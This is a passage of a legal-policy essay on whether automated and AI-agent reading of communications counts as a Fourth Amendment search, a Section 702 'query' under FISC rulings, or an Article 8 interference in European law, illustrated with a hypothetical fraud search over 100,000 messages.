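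The disputes begin when police open a flagged file. Under the private search doctrine, the government may repeat a search that a private party has already done, but it needs a warrant to go further. In *Jacobsen*, a leading example, FedEx employees had opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder before federal agents inspected it, so the agents' inspection revealed little new. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received a parcel of films by mistake. Its employees saw from the labels that the films were probably obscene, and tried to view one by holding it up to the light. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that they had significantly expanded the private search.

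Sometimes no employee at the provider looks at a matched file before a police officer opens it. The courts then have to decide whether the software's match is legally equivalent to a private person viewing the file.

The Tenth Circuit considered a closely related question in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and an NCMEC analyst opened all four. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, held that NCMEC was a governmental body or agent and that it had gone beyond AOL's search by viewing the three images the software had not flagged. He suggested that the government would have had a better case if the analyst had opened only the matched image, but warned that opening even that one might reveal something new if the match was mistaken.

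Two appeals courts have allowed police to open a matched file without a warrant. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), Microsoft's software had flagged files in a man's cloud storage. The Fifth Circuit compared the detective who opened them to the agents who tested the powder in *Jacobsen*, because viewing the files "merely confirmed" what the match had indicated. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), which concerned Gmail attachments, the Sixth Circuit relied on the accuracy of hash matching rather than on the powder test. The match gave the police "virtual certainty" about what the files were before they opened them. In the court's view, the user had already lost his privacy in the files when Google matched them.

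The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), on nearly identical facts. Nobody at Google had viewed the defendant's files. A detective opened them and learned exactly what they showed, and the government used that information to obtain a warrant and prosecute the defendant. The court thought this was closer to the use of the projector in *Walter*.

The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024). Google keeps the hash of a known image but not the image itself, so it couldn't learn from a match how many children a picture showed or how old they were. The court compared the match to the labels on the film boxes in *Walter v. United States* (1980), which might justify a warrant but didn't show what was on the film. The court was willing to assume that hash matching was highly reliable, but the Google employee had looked at a different file, and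 the police learned more by viewing Maher's than Google had learned by matching it.

The courts mostly agree about what hash matching can do, but they disagree about whether near-certainty that a file belongs to an illegal category is equivalent to someone having seen it. *Wilson* and *Maher* fit well with Kerr's exposure test, because they treat the first human look as a separate event with its own effect on privacy. The Supreme Court has declined to hear several of these cases. According to Park, the situation in these cases is fairly rare, because NCMEC's analysts often view a file before the police receive it.

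The case law would be harder to apply to an agent. An agent could tell the police that a user had offered to sell fentanyl pills, and summarise the conversation, which is much more than Google could say about the image in *Maher*. But its interpretation of slang lacks the "virtual certainty" that persuaded the Sixth Circuit. Park imagines two companies that use the same algorithm to detect fentanyl sales. At one, a moderator reads each flagged conversation before reporting it, and the police could then read it without a warrant under either approach. The other reports automatically, and Park finds it less clear whether the police would need a warrant under the approach in *Reddick* and *Miller*.

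Treating a machine's reading like a person's would reduce privacy when a private company runs the machine. If the company's agent counted as a human reader, the private search doctrine might let the police read any message that the agent had already read and passed on. Someone who wants an agent's reading to count as a search when the police run the agent may well want the opposite rule when a company runs it.

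### *Chatrie v. United States*

In 2026, the Supreme Court considered a case involving a search of a very large database. In a February blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2026), Kerr described his article as especially relevant to the case.

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant for Google's Location History, which recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes. The warrant set out three steps. Google first gave the police anonymised data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. The police chose nine of them and received records of their movements over two hours, including places outside the 150-metre radius. They then narrowed the list to three and obtained those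 users' names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom federal prosecutors charged with the robbery.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, held that people reasonably expect their phones' location records to be private, and that the police intruded on that expectation by acquiring even two hours of records from Google. The government argued that tracking someone into a private home would probably be a search but that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan replied: "Whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds." Officers can't know in advance what they will find, so whether their action is a search has to be settled from the start.

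The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. Kagan refused to apply it to records people create through ordinary phone use. She compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. That comparison should help anyone who objects to the police obtaining a large archive of messages from a provider.

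The Court did not decide whether the scan of Google's database was a search. Kagan's holding concerns data that the police "acquired" or "accessed", and here officers reviewed what they received. Chatrie argued that the first step was like an unconstitutional general warrant, which lets officials search wherever they like. The Court sent the dispute about the warrant back to the Fourth Circuit. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that the second and third steps were unlawful because the warrant gave officers no criteria for narrowing the list. The officers first asked for further data on all 19 users, and reduced the number only because Google insisted.

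Gorsuch, by then a justice, agreed that there had been a search but rejected the *Katz* test. Using an 1828 dictionary, he defined a search as looking "over or through for the purpose of finding something". Under that definition, the government began searching when it compelled Google "to rummage through" Chatrie's data at the first step, before any officer saw a result. No other justice joined his opinion, but its reasoning would be the easiest to extend to an AI agent that the government uses to go through people's mail.

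The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a split among lower courts over how to treat the scan of a large database. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant because Google had to go through the records of 592 million accounts to answer it, even though the scan returned few results. The Colorado Supreme Court took almost the opposite view in *People v. Seymour* (2023), after police investigating a fatal arson had asked Google who had searched for the address of the house. Google ran the query against an enormous store of searches, but the court held that the search terms "dramatically" reduced the intrusion. Neither court had to consider a scan by a system that can interpret what it processes.

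Each side can draw on Kagan's opinion. She wrote that the government's ability to reach everyone's movements gives it "a virtual panopticon", and that officers' ability to pick out the few hours they want doesn't make the invasion any smaller. That fits poorly with measuring a search by its filter, but she was explaining why a search had taken place. When she discussed what makes a warrant specific enough, she mentioned the area and period it covers and the nature of the technology, and cited a brief Kerr had filed. Under that reasoning, the filter setting could matter a good deal.

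### AI in police work

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026), published shortly before the ruling, covers police access to people's conversations with chatbots, as well as surveillance tools that use AI.

Investigators have already used chatbot histories in arson, fraud and vandalism cases. No federal court appeared to have decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in those histories, and the Service expected that much would depend on the third-party doctrine. *Chatrie* has since strengthened the users' argument, at least for chatbots on phones, but doesn't settle the question.

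In one of the Service's examples, the size of the search depends on whether a court looks at the filter or the database. In September 2025, federal investigators were trying to identify a suspect in a child exploitation case. The suspect had told an undercover officer about some unrelated conversations with ChatGPT, including one that asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had written that prompt. That filter is extremely narrow and probably picks out one person. But if a court looked at the database instead, and OpenAI had to check every user's conversations to find the prompt, the same request could be a search of millions of people.

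The analysis mainly covers cameras that read vehicle number plates. Some suppliers now let police search the images with phrases such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". Federal courts have generally found that using these cameras is not a search, either because anyone can see a number plate or because the databases reveal less than a phone's location history does. Some judges have warned that AI could change this. One asked when using cameras with AI would become too intrusive, but did not answer the question. Another court said that automated tracking and AI could turn camera footage into a much fuller picture of someone's life. Both concerns are about how much the government can work out by combining records, which an agent might do without showing its intermediate results to anyone.

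### Objections to the exposure test

Kerr's critics disagree with him partly about what the harm is. Ferguson (2024) argues in *Digital Rummaging* that the Fourth Amendment has long guarded against officials rummaging through people's possessions, and that courts should apply this principle to smart-home data and long-term camera surveillance. If the harm is the government's power to go through everything, it matters little whether software or a person does the searching. The Fifth Circuit used similar language in *Smith* when it objected to "exploratory rummaging" through Google's records.

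Kerr replies that when a program scans a record and reveals nothing about it, the government has learned nothing about the person concerned. Counting every scanned record as searched would also have sweeping consequences. Finding one suspect's account in a provider's database can involve checking every other customer's account, and few people would call that a search of every customer. When the Fifth Circuit decided *Smith*, Kerr warned that its reasoning might rule out many other digital warrants.

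This answer works well for simple filters, but it depends on the unselected records disappearing from view. An agent's transcript may preserve the text of every message it read, and its operator can ask a different question the next day. Kerr would treat the second question as a new search with its own filter setting. That protects people if the police need new authority for each question and their questions are recorded.

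*Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a critical review of Kerr's work on digital searches, raises a different objection. It argues that Kerr offers no account of the Amendment's core values to guide hard cases and relies largely on analogies with physical searches. The same scan can support more than one analogy. It resembles a dog sniff because it reveals little, but it also resembles a constable reading every letter in a house because the reader understands each one.

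Kerr's general theory is more about method than values. In a 2011 article, he argued that when technology gives the police or criminals a large advantage, courts adjust the rules to roughly restore the earlier balance of power. He could accept a stricter rule for agents under that theory. Reading 100,000 messages used to take a team of officers many weeks, and the labor involved limited how often they did it. If an agent removes that labor, restoring the old balance may require a limit on machine reading even where no person sees the text.

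The most important objection for agents is that a machine can now act on what it finds. When Kerr wrote in 2005, a forensic program could do little to a suspect until an analyst looked at its output, so a rule that applied once a human saw the data usually took effect before anyone suffered consequences. An agent can put a name on a list or trigger another system by itself. Kerr's 2010 argument about seizure offers some protection, because the police would need lawful authority to copy the messages, but it offers much less if they already hold the messages lawfully.

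### What the test counts in the running example

Suppose a police force obtains the 100,000 messages from an email provider and has its agent look for fraud in them. *Chatrie* suggests that obtaining them is already a search, because Kagan treated emails as something people reasonably expect to keep from the government. The Second Circuit in *Maher* and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) had held that people ordinarily have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their email. But on a strict version of Kerr's test, obtaining the messages would be a seizure, and no search would occur until someone saw something. On either view, the police would probably need a warrant, whose terms would determine what the agent could look for.

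Under the exposure test, the agent's reading is not a search as long as no person sees the results. The 12 messages are searched when they appear on the investigator's screen, while the 385 recorded only in the agent's notes are not searched unless someone opens the notes. An officer who reads a one-line summary there learns information about a message, which is enough for a search under Kerr's 2005 definition even if the officer never opens the message itself.

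The investigator knows that the agent read the 99,600 messages without notes while looking for fraud, so the lack of a note implies that the agent found nothing worth recording. For fraud, this reveals very little about any one person. If the agent had instead been told to identify everyone who had *not* mentioned attending a certain church, the lack of a note would reveal a great deal, because it would imply that the person had mentioned attending. The filter-setting approach can distinguish between these two scans, but counting only the messages on the investigator's screen cannot. On the approach taken in *Smith*, the police would have searched all 100,000 messages in either case, and on Gorsuch's definition they probably would have too.

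The three people on the watch list are the hardest to classify. Nobody has seen the messages that put them there. An officer who sees a name on the list learns that the agent found signs of fraud in that person's mail. This reveals something about a private message, much as the beeper's signal in *Karo* revealed something about the inside of a house. Under the exposure test, the search therefore happens when someone reads the list, perhaps months later and in another agency. If another program checks the list and automatically blocks a payment, the person may lose access to money without any search of the message.

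## Query: the surveillance court's ruling on automated reading

In an opinion of 11 April 2023, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) considered when software processing intercepted data carries out a "query", the step that triggers most of the rules on searching for Americans. The court held that a system can trigger those rules without showing a message to anyone, if it uses what it finds.

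### Searching what the agencies already hold

Section 702 of FISA allows US intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners they reasonably believe are abroad from companies inside the United States, without a warrant for each target. The agencies specify an email address or other identifier, and the provider must help them obtain the traffic for that identifier. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, writes in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) that there were almost 350,000 targets in 2025. Many targets write to Americans, so the agencies also store Americans' messages, though the NSA has refused to say how many.

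Four agencies can use the data: the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center. The FISC reviews their general procedures for choosing targets, for limiting what they keep and share about Americans ("minimisation"), and for searching the stored data. It does not approve individual targets.

The statute defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" raw communications of or about US persons (citizens, permanent residents and some organisations). An analyst who types an American's email address into the database is making a query. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the student note in the *Texas Law Review*, the analyst must have a foreign intelligence purpose, avoid overly broad terms and record facts that justify the search before running it. At the NSA, the general counsel's office must approve any term that identifies an American.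 Agencies must keep a record of every such term.

Patel reports that the FISC found "persistent and widespread" FBI violations of these rules, including searches for people arrested during protests and checks on political donors. Congress amended Section 702 in April 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, the changes included closer oversight and annual training for FBI staff on queries.

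Courts disagree about whether each query needs its own justification under the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit treated a query as a separate event that must itself be reasonable. It feared that if domestic police could search such a vast store on request, "the program begins to look more like a dragnet". A district court ruled in the same case in 2025 that the government's queries had violated the Amendment. The FISC has consistently disagreed because it finds that the procedures as a whole protect Americans well enough. Its position makes the definition of a query especially important, because many of those procedures don't apply to activities outside the definition.

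### The exemption for "processing"

In 2023 the government asked the court to approve new NSA procedures under which "processing" would not count as a query. Processing includes whatever is needed to make raw data intelligible, along with "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, gives labelling and indexing as examples in its *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*. ODNI explains that analysts often can't search data until software has processed it. Software might decode an intercepted email, translate it from Arabic, label it as about shipping and add it to an index without making a query.

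The exemption does not cover an action that "presents information for human inspection", or one that involves no human inspection but "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention. This affirmative-use exception matters most for AI agents because it applies when no person looks.

An action that loses the exemption is a query only if it meets the statute's definition, which requires someone or something to use terms to retrieve information.

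### What counts as retrieving

The government argued that retrieval requires a human reader, so software makes no query unless it fetches data for a person to inspect. An amicus, an outside lawyer the court appointed to advise it, argued that using terms to copy data from one system to another counts as a query. The court rejected both positions. The table shows where the three readings differ.

| Activity | Government | Amicus | Court |
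|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst's search puts messages on a screen | Query | Query | Query |
| Software uses terms to copy messages to another system, where nobody sees or uses them | Not a query | Query | Not a query |
| Software uses terms to find an American's messages and puts that person on a list without showing anyone the messages | Not a query | Query | Query |

The court objected to the government's interpretation using an example from air travel. An algorithm could use Section 702 data to add an American to a watch list for heightened scrutiny at airports without any official reading the messages behind the listing. The traveller would face extra checks, but under the government's interpretation the agency would have made no query and so would not have needed to justify one. The court reasoned that privacy concerns arise when a system divulges information about an American or uses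 it. According to the summary of the opinion in *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, it makes no difference whether a human analyst or an algorithm inspects what the system retrieves.

The amicus's reading would have classed much routine computing as queries. Agencies must record each query term that identifies an American, so they would have had to make a record whenever software used such a term to move or sort data. The court counted this burden against the reading. It also saw little privacy benefit, because data that software has only converted or organised remains inert until someone retrieves and uses it.

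Deciding which terms identify Americans is difficult even for ordinary queries. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes three rounds of reviews that found errors in 5.7, 2.3 and 7.5 per cent of the FBI records examined. One field office accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors in the last round.

The court treated everything from the choice of terms to the retrieval of information as a single action, so an agency cannot avoid the query rules by splitting a search in two. Otherwise, software could apply the terms and gather the matching messages in a folder, which the agency would call processing, and an analyst could then open the folder without typing a term.

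The court also approved a classified NSA system that automatically draws smaller datasets from a larger pool. The smaller sets were less likely to contain information about Americans, and analysts still had to make an ordinary query to reach anything in them.

On the Fourth Amendment, the court described human examination of protected communications as "a substantial intrusion", but a reasonable one if the agency had acquired the communications properly and found them through a valid query. The court considered automated processing much less intrusive and thought it could even improve privacy. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* points out that the court did not explain why a machine's review intrudes less than a person's.

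The explanation is fairly obvious for an index of words, which reveals nothing until someone searches it. It is less obvious for a language model, which may have to infer what a writer believes or intends to label a message. The definition of processing sets no limit on what a label can contain. An agency could have a model label every message with its author's apparent political views, and this would still seem to count as processing until someone retrieved the labels or a system acted on them.

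### The CIA's tool

In April 2024 Judge Anthony Trenga considered a CIA system that the court described as "a new capability" designed "to help CIA personnel review large volumes of information efficiently". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*, which quotes these phrases, notes that the government redacted the details. According to the *Texas Law Review* note, the system mines and processes Section 702 data as it arrives. Analysts must choose to use it when they make a query, and it then returns only information related to the query's terms.

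The CIA's procedures do not exempt processing, so Trenga could not directly apply the NSA's definition. But he followed the reasoning of the 2023 opinion and held that the system's automatic work was not a query. ODNI (2024) summarised the decision as approving more efficient processing "in a manner that does not involve a query".

Neither ruling publicly settles how the FISC would treat an AI agent. If the court has analysed the use of AI under Section 702, that analysis remains classified, according to Patel. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers from the unredacted text, and from how commercial search engines work, that the CIA's tool resembles a search engine built on a language model. This is a guess that the court did not confirm.

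A search engine of this kind converts each document into a list of numbers called an embedding. Documents with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the analyst's question the same way and returns the documents whose numbers are closest. An ordinary index matches words, so a search for "fraud" would miss an email about "tidying up the March invoices", but a search by meaning might find it. If the note's inference is right, the court has allowed software to prepare every message for this kind of search before anyone has a reason to look for it.

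### Filters that made queries

The next dispute concerned much simpler software. An FBI system let staff open a list of people who had been in contact with a surveillance target, select one and review that person's communications. A drop-down menu showed how many times each person appeared. Someone using the menu might have thought they were just filtering results they already had.

In September 2024 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered the government to report on whether this "participants filter" was making queries. According to the court's 2025 opinion, the Justice Department answered that each selection ran a new query on the raw data, with the participant's account as the search term. The department had no access to historical data that would show whether those queries had met the legal standard. The FBI switched the filter off on the department's instructions and promised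 to explain to the court how it would follow the query rules if it ever switched the filter on again.

The episode makes the FBI's compliance figures harder to interpret. The same opinion reports that 171 of 19,364 audited queries, or 0.9 per cent, failed to meet the standard. An audit can only cover queries an agency knows it has made, and the FBI hadn't recognised its use of the filter as querying.

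The opinion also describes software that may have treated a machine's action as human review. The FBI must generally delete raw Section 702 data if it hasn't reviewed the data within five years after the certification used to obtain it expires. Automatic alerts in one FBI system marked stored items, and the deletion software could treat any marking as a sign that the FBI had reviewed the item and keep it longer. One alert marked items as empty, sometimes wrongly. For example, an email with no body text may still have information in its header.

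The FBI deactivated that alert in October 2024, but it couldn't tell which existing markings a machine had made. The court thought the effect on privacy was probably small, because items marked as empty were likely to contain little data. The same mistake could be more serious with an AI agent that annotates every message it reads.

The FISC apparently ruled on filters again in March 2026, but the government has kept the ruling secret. Accounts of it rely on press reports and on what officials have disclosed. Summarizing those reports, the Brennan Center for Justice wrote that the FBI had used another similar tool to make queries without following the 2024 amendments, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), a secondhand account of reporting by WIRED and *The New York Times*, adds that the court treated narrowing intercepted data to an American's messages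 as a search for that American. The court reportedly ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools, and the Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling.

If these accounts are accurate, the agencies can't avoid the query rules by replacing a search box with a menu. But the reported tools show analysts messages, so the ruling may add little about machines that use information without a human inspecting it.

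### An expired statute and an unreleased ruling

The government has 180 days to publish FISC opinions that contain significant legal interpretations, The American Prospect reports. The deadline for the March ruling was 13 September 2026. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law by withholding the ruling. Laperruque (2026) made the same accusation in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* The ruling was still secret in late November. The privacy group EPIC requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in October, received no response, and sued ODNI on 24 November.

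Section 702 expired in June 2026. Patel attributes the lapse to long-standing disagreements over reform and to some lawmakers' concerns about a nomination to an intelligence post. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* reported debate at the time over what a lapse would mean. The surveillance has still continued, because the FISC's March approval runs until 17 March 2027. EPIC calls the secret opinion "the only legal document keeping the surveillance program alive".

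Supporters of Section 702 want Congress to renew it before newly elected members take their seats in January. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects that waiting until next year would produce "a very different 702". Privacy advocates say an early renewal would disregard the midterm voters, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

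Many reformers want agencies to get a warrant before making queries about Americans. If that became law, the distinction between querying and processing would matter more than it does now, because it could determine whether an agency needed a judge's permission.

### Observability and advance reasons

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that an automated system should receive closer scrutiny only if it makes protected information observable. The note compares such a system to a sealed space, where whatever software does to the data is invisible and therefore harmless. It says the law should examine the acts that move information out, such as an analyst's query, which puts messages on a screen.

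This is a broader version of Kerr's exposure argument, since it doesn't require anyone to see the original message. In the air-travel example, a person can observe that the system has added a traveller to the list, and for the note this is enough. (The note describes a no-fly list, but the court's example involved only heightened scrutiny.)

The definition the court approved refers to human inspection and affirmative use, rather than observability, which is the note's test. The two tests usually lead to the same result, but they could differ if an agent uses a message internally. Suppose an agent reads an American's email, concludes that one of the sender's foreign contacts is suspicious, and chooses the next thousand messages to read on that basis. The note's test would not apply yet, because nobody outside the system can observe anything, but the agent has arguably already made affirmative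 use of the email for intelligence analysis. The court's test could therefore protect the sender earlier, though it would be harder to enforce, because an overseer would have to find out why the agent chose those messages.

The note also argues that the court has effectively required a human analyst for every query. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. An analyst must record a factual justification before searching the protected data.
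2. It is difficult to explain a machine-learning model's decisions in advance.
3. Current AI systems therefore can't justify a query unless they have already read protected data.
4. So AI can process Section 702 data, but a person has to initiate and justify each query.

The requirement in step 1 comes from the query procedures, but the conclusion is the note's own. The court held that the query rules still apply when a machine makes affirmative use of information, but it did not hold that a machine could never satisfy them. The note also allows that a system might satisfy them if it can give its reasons beforehand.

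Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. The rules require a reason why a particular search is likely to find foreign intelligence, and an agent can write that reason before it searches, even if the model's internal workings are hard to explain. It could base the reason on a tip from another agency, for example, without reading any Section 702 data. An investigator could also give the agent a reason at the start. It is less clear whether a court would accept a reason that no person had checked.

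The 2025 opinion describes an NSA system that can automatically search Section 702 data for identifiers the agency already monitors under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs much of its work abroad. The court pressed the government on whether these searches met the query standard, since the NSA hadn't confirmed that they did. The government replied that suspending them would "significantly degrade" the NSA's reports, and in December 2024 it concluded that the searches met the standard. As the opinion describes it, the problem was the lack of justification for the search terms, not the automation itself.

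The rules are harder to apply to long chains of searches. An agent's reason for its tenth search may come from something it read during the ninth. Human analysts follow leads this way too, but they have to record a justification for each query. An agent could write thousands of justifications in an afternoon, and a supervisor could not check them all carefully.

### When nobody types a name

The rules on searching for Americans assume that someone enters a name, an email address or another identifier. Patel objects that a language model matches text by meaning, so it can find a particular American without an identifier. If an analyst asks who is organising a protest, the model may identify a woman whose messages never contain the word "protest". It can also write and refine its own search terms, or have an agent run them. In Patel's view, the model gets around limits on access to specific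 Americans' information "by accessing all Americans' information".

The 2023 ruling partly answers this. When the model shows the woman's messages to the analyst, it presents information for human inspection, so the agency can't classify the search as processing. The analyst's question probably also counts as using "terms". The general standard for queries would then apply, and a question about a domestic protest might well lack a foreign intelligence purpose. But the additional safeguards, such as the NSA's legal approval and the records of search terms, apply only when a term identifies an American. The question identifies nobody, so Patel's objection threatens these safeguards most.

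Patel also argues that language models weaken masking. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name has to make a formal request, and the agency that wrote the report evaluates and records it. A model that can read many reports may be able to work out who USP1 is from the surrounding details, without a request or an obvious record. The query rules would do little to prevent this, because they cover raw data and not the finished reports that agencies circulate.

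Her argument about retention concerns the limited time staff have to review messages. Agencies generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing that it serves an authorised foreign intelligence need. A model could write such justifications for huge amounts of material, and the official might approve them with little scrutiny. Analysts might also keep more in the hope that a model would later find connections they had missed. The FBI's alerts give this concern some support, since simple automatic markings may already have caused the agency to keep data longer than the rules allowed.

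Patel describes what these models make possible and does not document an agency using one to unmask people or keep data longer. Secrecy would make such uses hard to detect, so her case for more disclosure is stronger than any estimate of how often they happen. She wants Congress to make agencies show that their limits on retention, masking and querying still work when they use language models.

The FISC's ruling also does not cover the large amount of surveillance conducted under Executive Order 12333, which lets agencies collect communications abroad in bulk without choosing specific targets. The NSA once recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. No court supervises collection under the order, and the FBI has no specific rules on searching the collected material for Americans. An agency could choose to apply the court's affirmative-use test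 to this material, but the ruling does not require it to.

### The fraud search as a query

Suppose the NSA lawfully holds the 100,000 messages as raw Section 702 data. An investigator tells an AI agent to look for signs that a foreign government is defrauding American companies, so the search has a foreign intelligence purpose.

The 99,600 messages without notes are probably not retrieved in the court's sense when they are copied into the agent's context window, since moving data between systems is not enough. If the agent only sorts the messages, and nobody sees or uses the result, its work looks like processing. But the exemption covers "machine-initiated" actions, and an investigator started this search. A court could treat the whole run, from the investigator's instruction to the results on the screen, as one query. Even then, the agent has arguably retrieved only the messages it presents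 or uses.

The 12 messages on the investigator's screen are the easiest to classify. The agent has presented them for human inspection, so the query rules apply.

The 3 messages that put people on the watch list closely resemble the court's air-travel example. Nobody looked at them, but the agent made affirmative use of them, so the agency can't rely on the exemption for processing. It could still argue that the agent made no query because it read the archive from beginning to end without using any "terms". That argument fits the statute's wording fairly well, but it doesn't fit the court's reasoning that an agency should not escape the query rules when an algorithm's findings affect someone.

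An entry such as "possibly fraudulent" in the agent's notes on the other 385 messages could be a label, which counts as processing, or a piece of intelligence analysis. Either way, the agent has produced information but has not clearly made affirmative use of it. Relying on some of these notes to decide whom to put on the watch list would be affirmative use. The query rules would also apply if an analyst searched the notes and read them.

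The agency's records of search terms may contain very little information about what the agent read. "Signs of fraud" does not identify an American, so the search might add no US-person terms to the log even if the agent read 100,000 messages. If the agent then searched the archive for the names of the three people on the watch list, and all three were Americans, the log should contain three terms, whether those searches returned 3 messages or 3,000. An overseer would learn which names the agent had searched for, but would need the agent's transcript to find out which messages it had read and why it had listed those people.

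## Interference under European and British law

The American disputes over acquisition, search and query are mostly about whether a machine's reading falls within a single legal term. If it doesn't, the rules attached to that term don't apply. Under European human rights law, courts decide first whether there was an interference with a right and then whether it was justified, so less depends on the first decision.

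Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their private life, home and correspondence. A court first asks whether a public authority has interfered with that right. If it has, the authority must show that the interference had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim such as national security, and was "necessary in a democratic society". British courts examine necessity through four questions, which Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, take from the case *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013):

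1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Would a less intrusive measure achieve it?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

A slight interference can pass this test with a modest justification, so a court can count machine reading as an interference without banning it. American judges have less flexibility. Police ordinarily need a warrant for anything a judge calls a search, which gives judges a reason to define the term narrowly. In Europe, most of the argument is about how serious an interference machine reading is and what safeguards it needs.

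### The stages of bulk interception

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, used to tap internet cables under a law passed in 2000. After Snowden's disclosures, human rights groups and journalists challenged the practice, and the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on it in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021).

GCHQ's computers filtered the traffic in two ways, and analysts could open only the communications that the filters selected. One method compared each communication with "strong selectors", such as a target's email address, and immediately discarded any that did not match. The other kept communications for a few days while it ran more complicated queries, then deleted any that the queries had not selected.

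The British government accepted that it had interfered with the applicants' rights, but argued that the only meaningful interference came when its system selected a communication for examination or an analyst examined it. By "selected" it meant placed on an index from which an analyst might choose. Until then, it said, a message was part of an "amorphous soup" of data, and searching that data affected people's rights only to the most minimal degree. The government also pointed out that its analysts could not base an intelligence report on a message that none of them had viewed. This meant that a person would always look before the agency acted, which is no longer assured if an AI agent can act on its own findings.

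The applicants agreed that examination by an analyst was a substantial interference, but they counted interception, storage and automated processing as separate interferences. They argued that advances in machine learning could make processing highly intrusive even if no individual viewed the data. They compared the store to a "well organised and indexed library" rather than to soup, to show how easily an agency could find any book it wanted. Clapper had used the same library image to narrow the meaning of "collect".

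The Court held that Article 8 applies at every stage, from interception and selection to examination and use, and that the interference increases as the process continues. It partly accepted the government's point, since it did not consider interception followed by immediate discarding "a particularly significant interference". But merely storing information about someone's private life interferes with their rights, even if the information is in a code that only a computer can process and few people can interpret. The Court added that automatic processing increases the need for safeguards.

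The Court did not give a formula for how the interference grows. The stages suggest that it grows because the agency learns more about fewer people and comes closer to acting on what it knows. The Court wrote that the need for safeguards is highest when "information about a particular person will be analysed" or when an analyst examines the content of communications. Only the second alternative mentions an analyst, so the first, read literally, could cover an agent that assesses a named person without showing anyone the result. But the Court was probably not thinking of such a system, and it described the third stage as the first time an analyst examines the material. The wording therefore supports the argument but does not settle it.

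The judgment requires "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, the agency must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent supervisors must be able to check its records. The authorisation must identify at least the types of selector. Selectors tied to an identifiable individual need a recorded justification and separate internal approval. The British system failed on several of these points, and the Court found a violation of Article 8, but it did not hold that bulk interception was unlawful in itself.

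An AI agent could be hard to fit into this scheme. The Court acknowledged that the stages may overlap or occur in a different order, but its safeguards depend on an agency being able to pause between them and decide whether to go further. An agent may select a message, analyse it and act on it within seconds. Its operator would have to build in the pauses, for instance by making the agent request approval before it searches for a named person.

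Privacy advocates had hoped for more from the case. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) points out that when a smaller chamber of the Court ruled on the same case in 2018, it treated access to data as "a separate and further interference". The Grand Chamber instead treated access as a later point in one continuous process. Duroy and Scheinin's *National Security as Exception* (2026) refers to the "proceduralisation of privacy" in the Court's case law on mass surveillance. A procedural approach risks letting a state that follows the required procedures keep expanding what its machines read, because it sets no upper limit on the amount.

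### The German number-plate cases

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has answered both yes and no to the simpler question of whether a machine interferes with someone's rights if it checks their data, finds nothing and immediately deletes it.

The first case concerned police laws in the states of Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008), a camera photographed passing vehicles, and software read their number plates and compared them with police files. If a plate was in the files, the system reported a match and stored the plate number with details such as the place and time, and the police might stop the car. If it wasn't, the system deleted the image and the plate number at once, according to the court's judgment.

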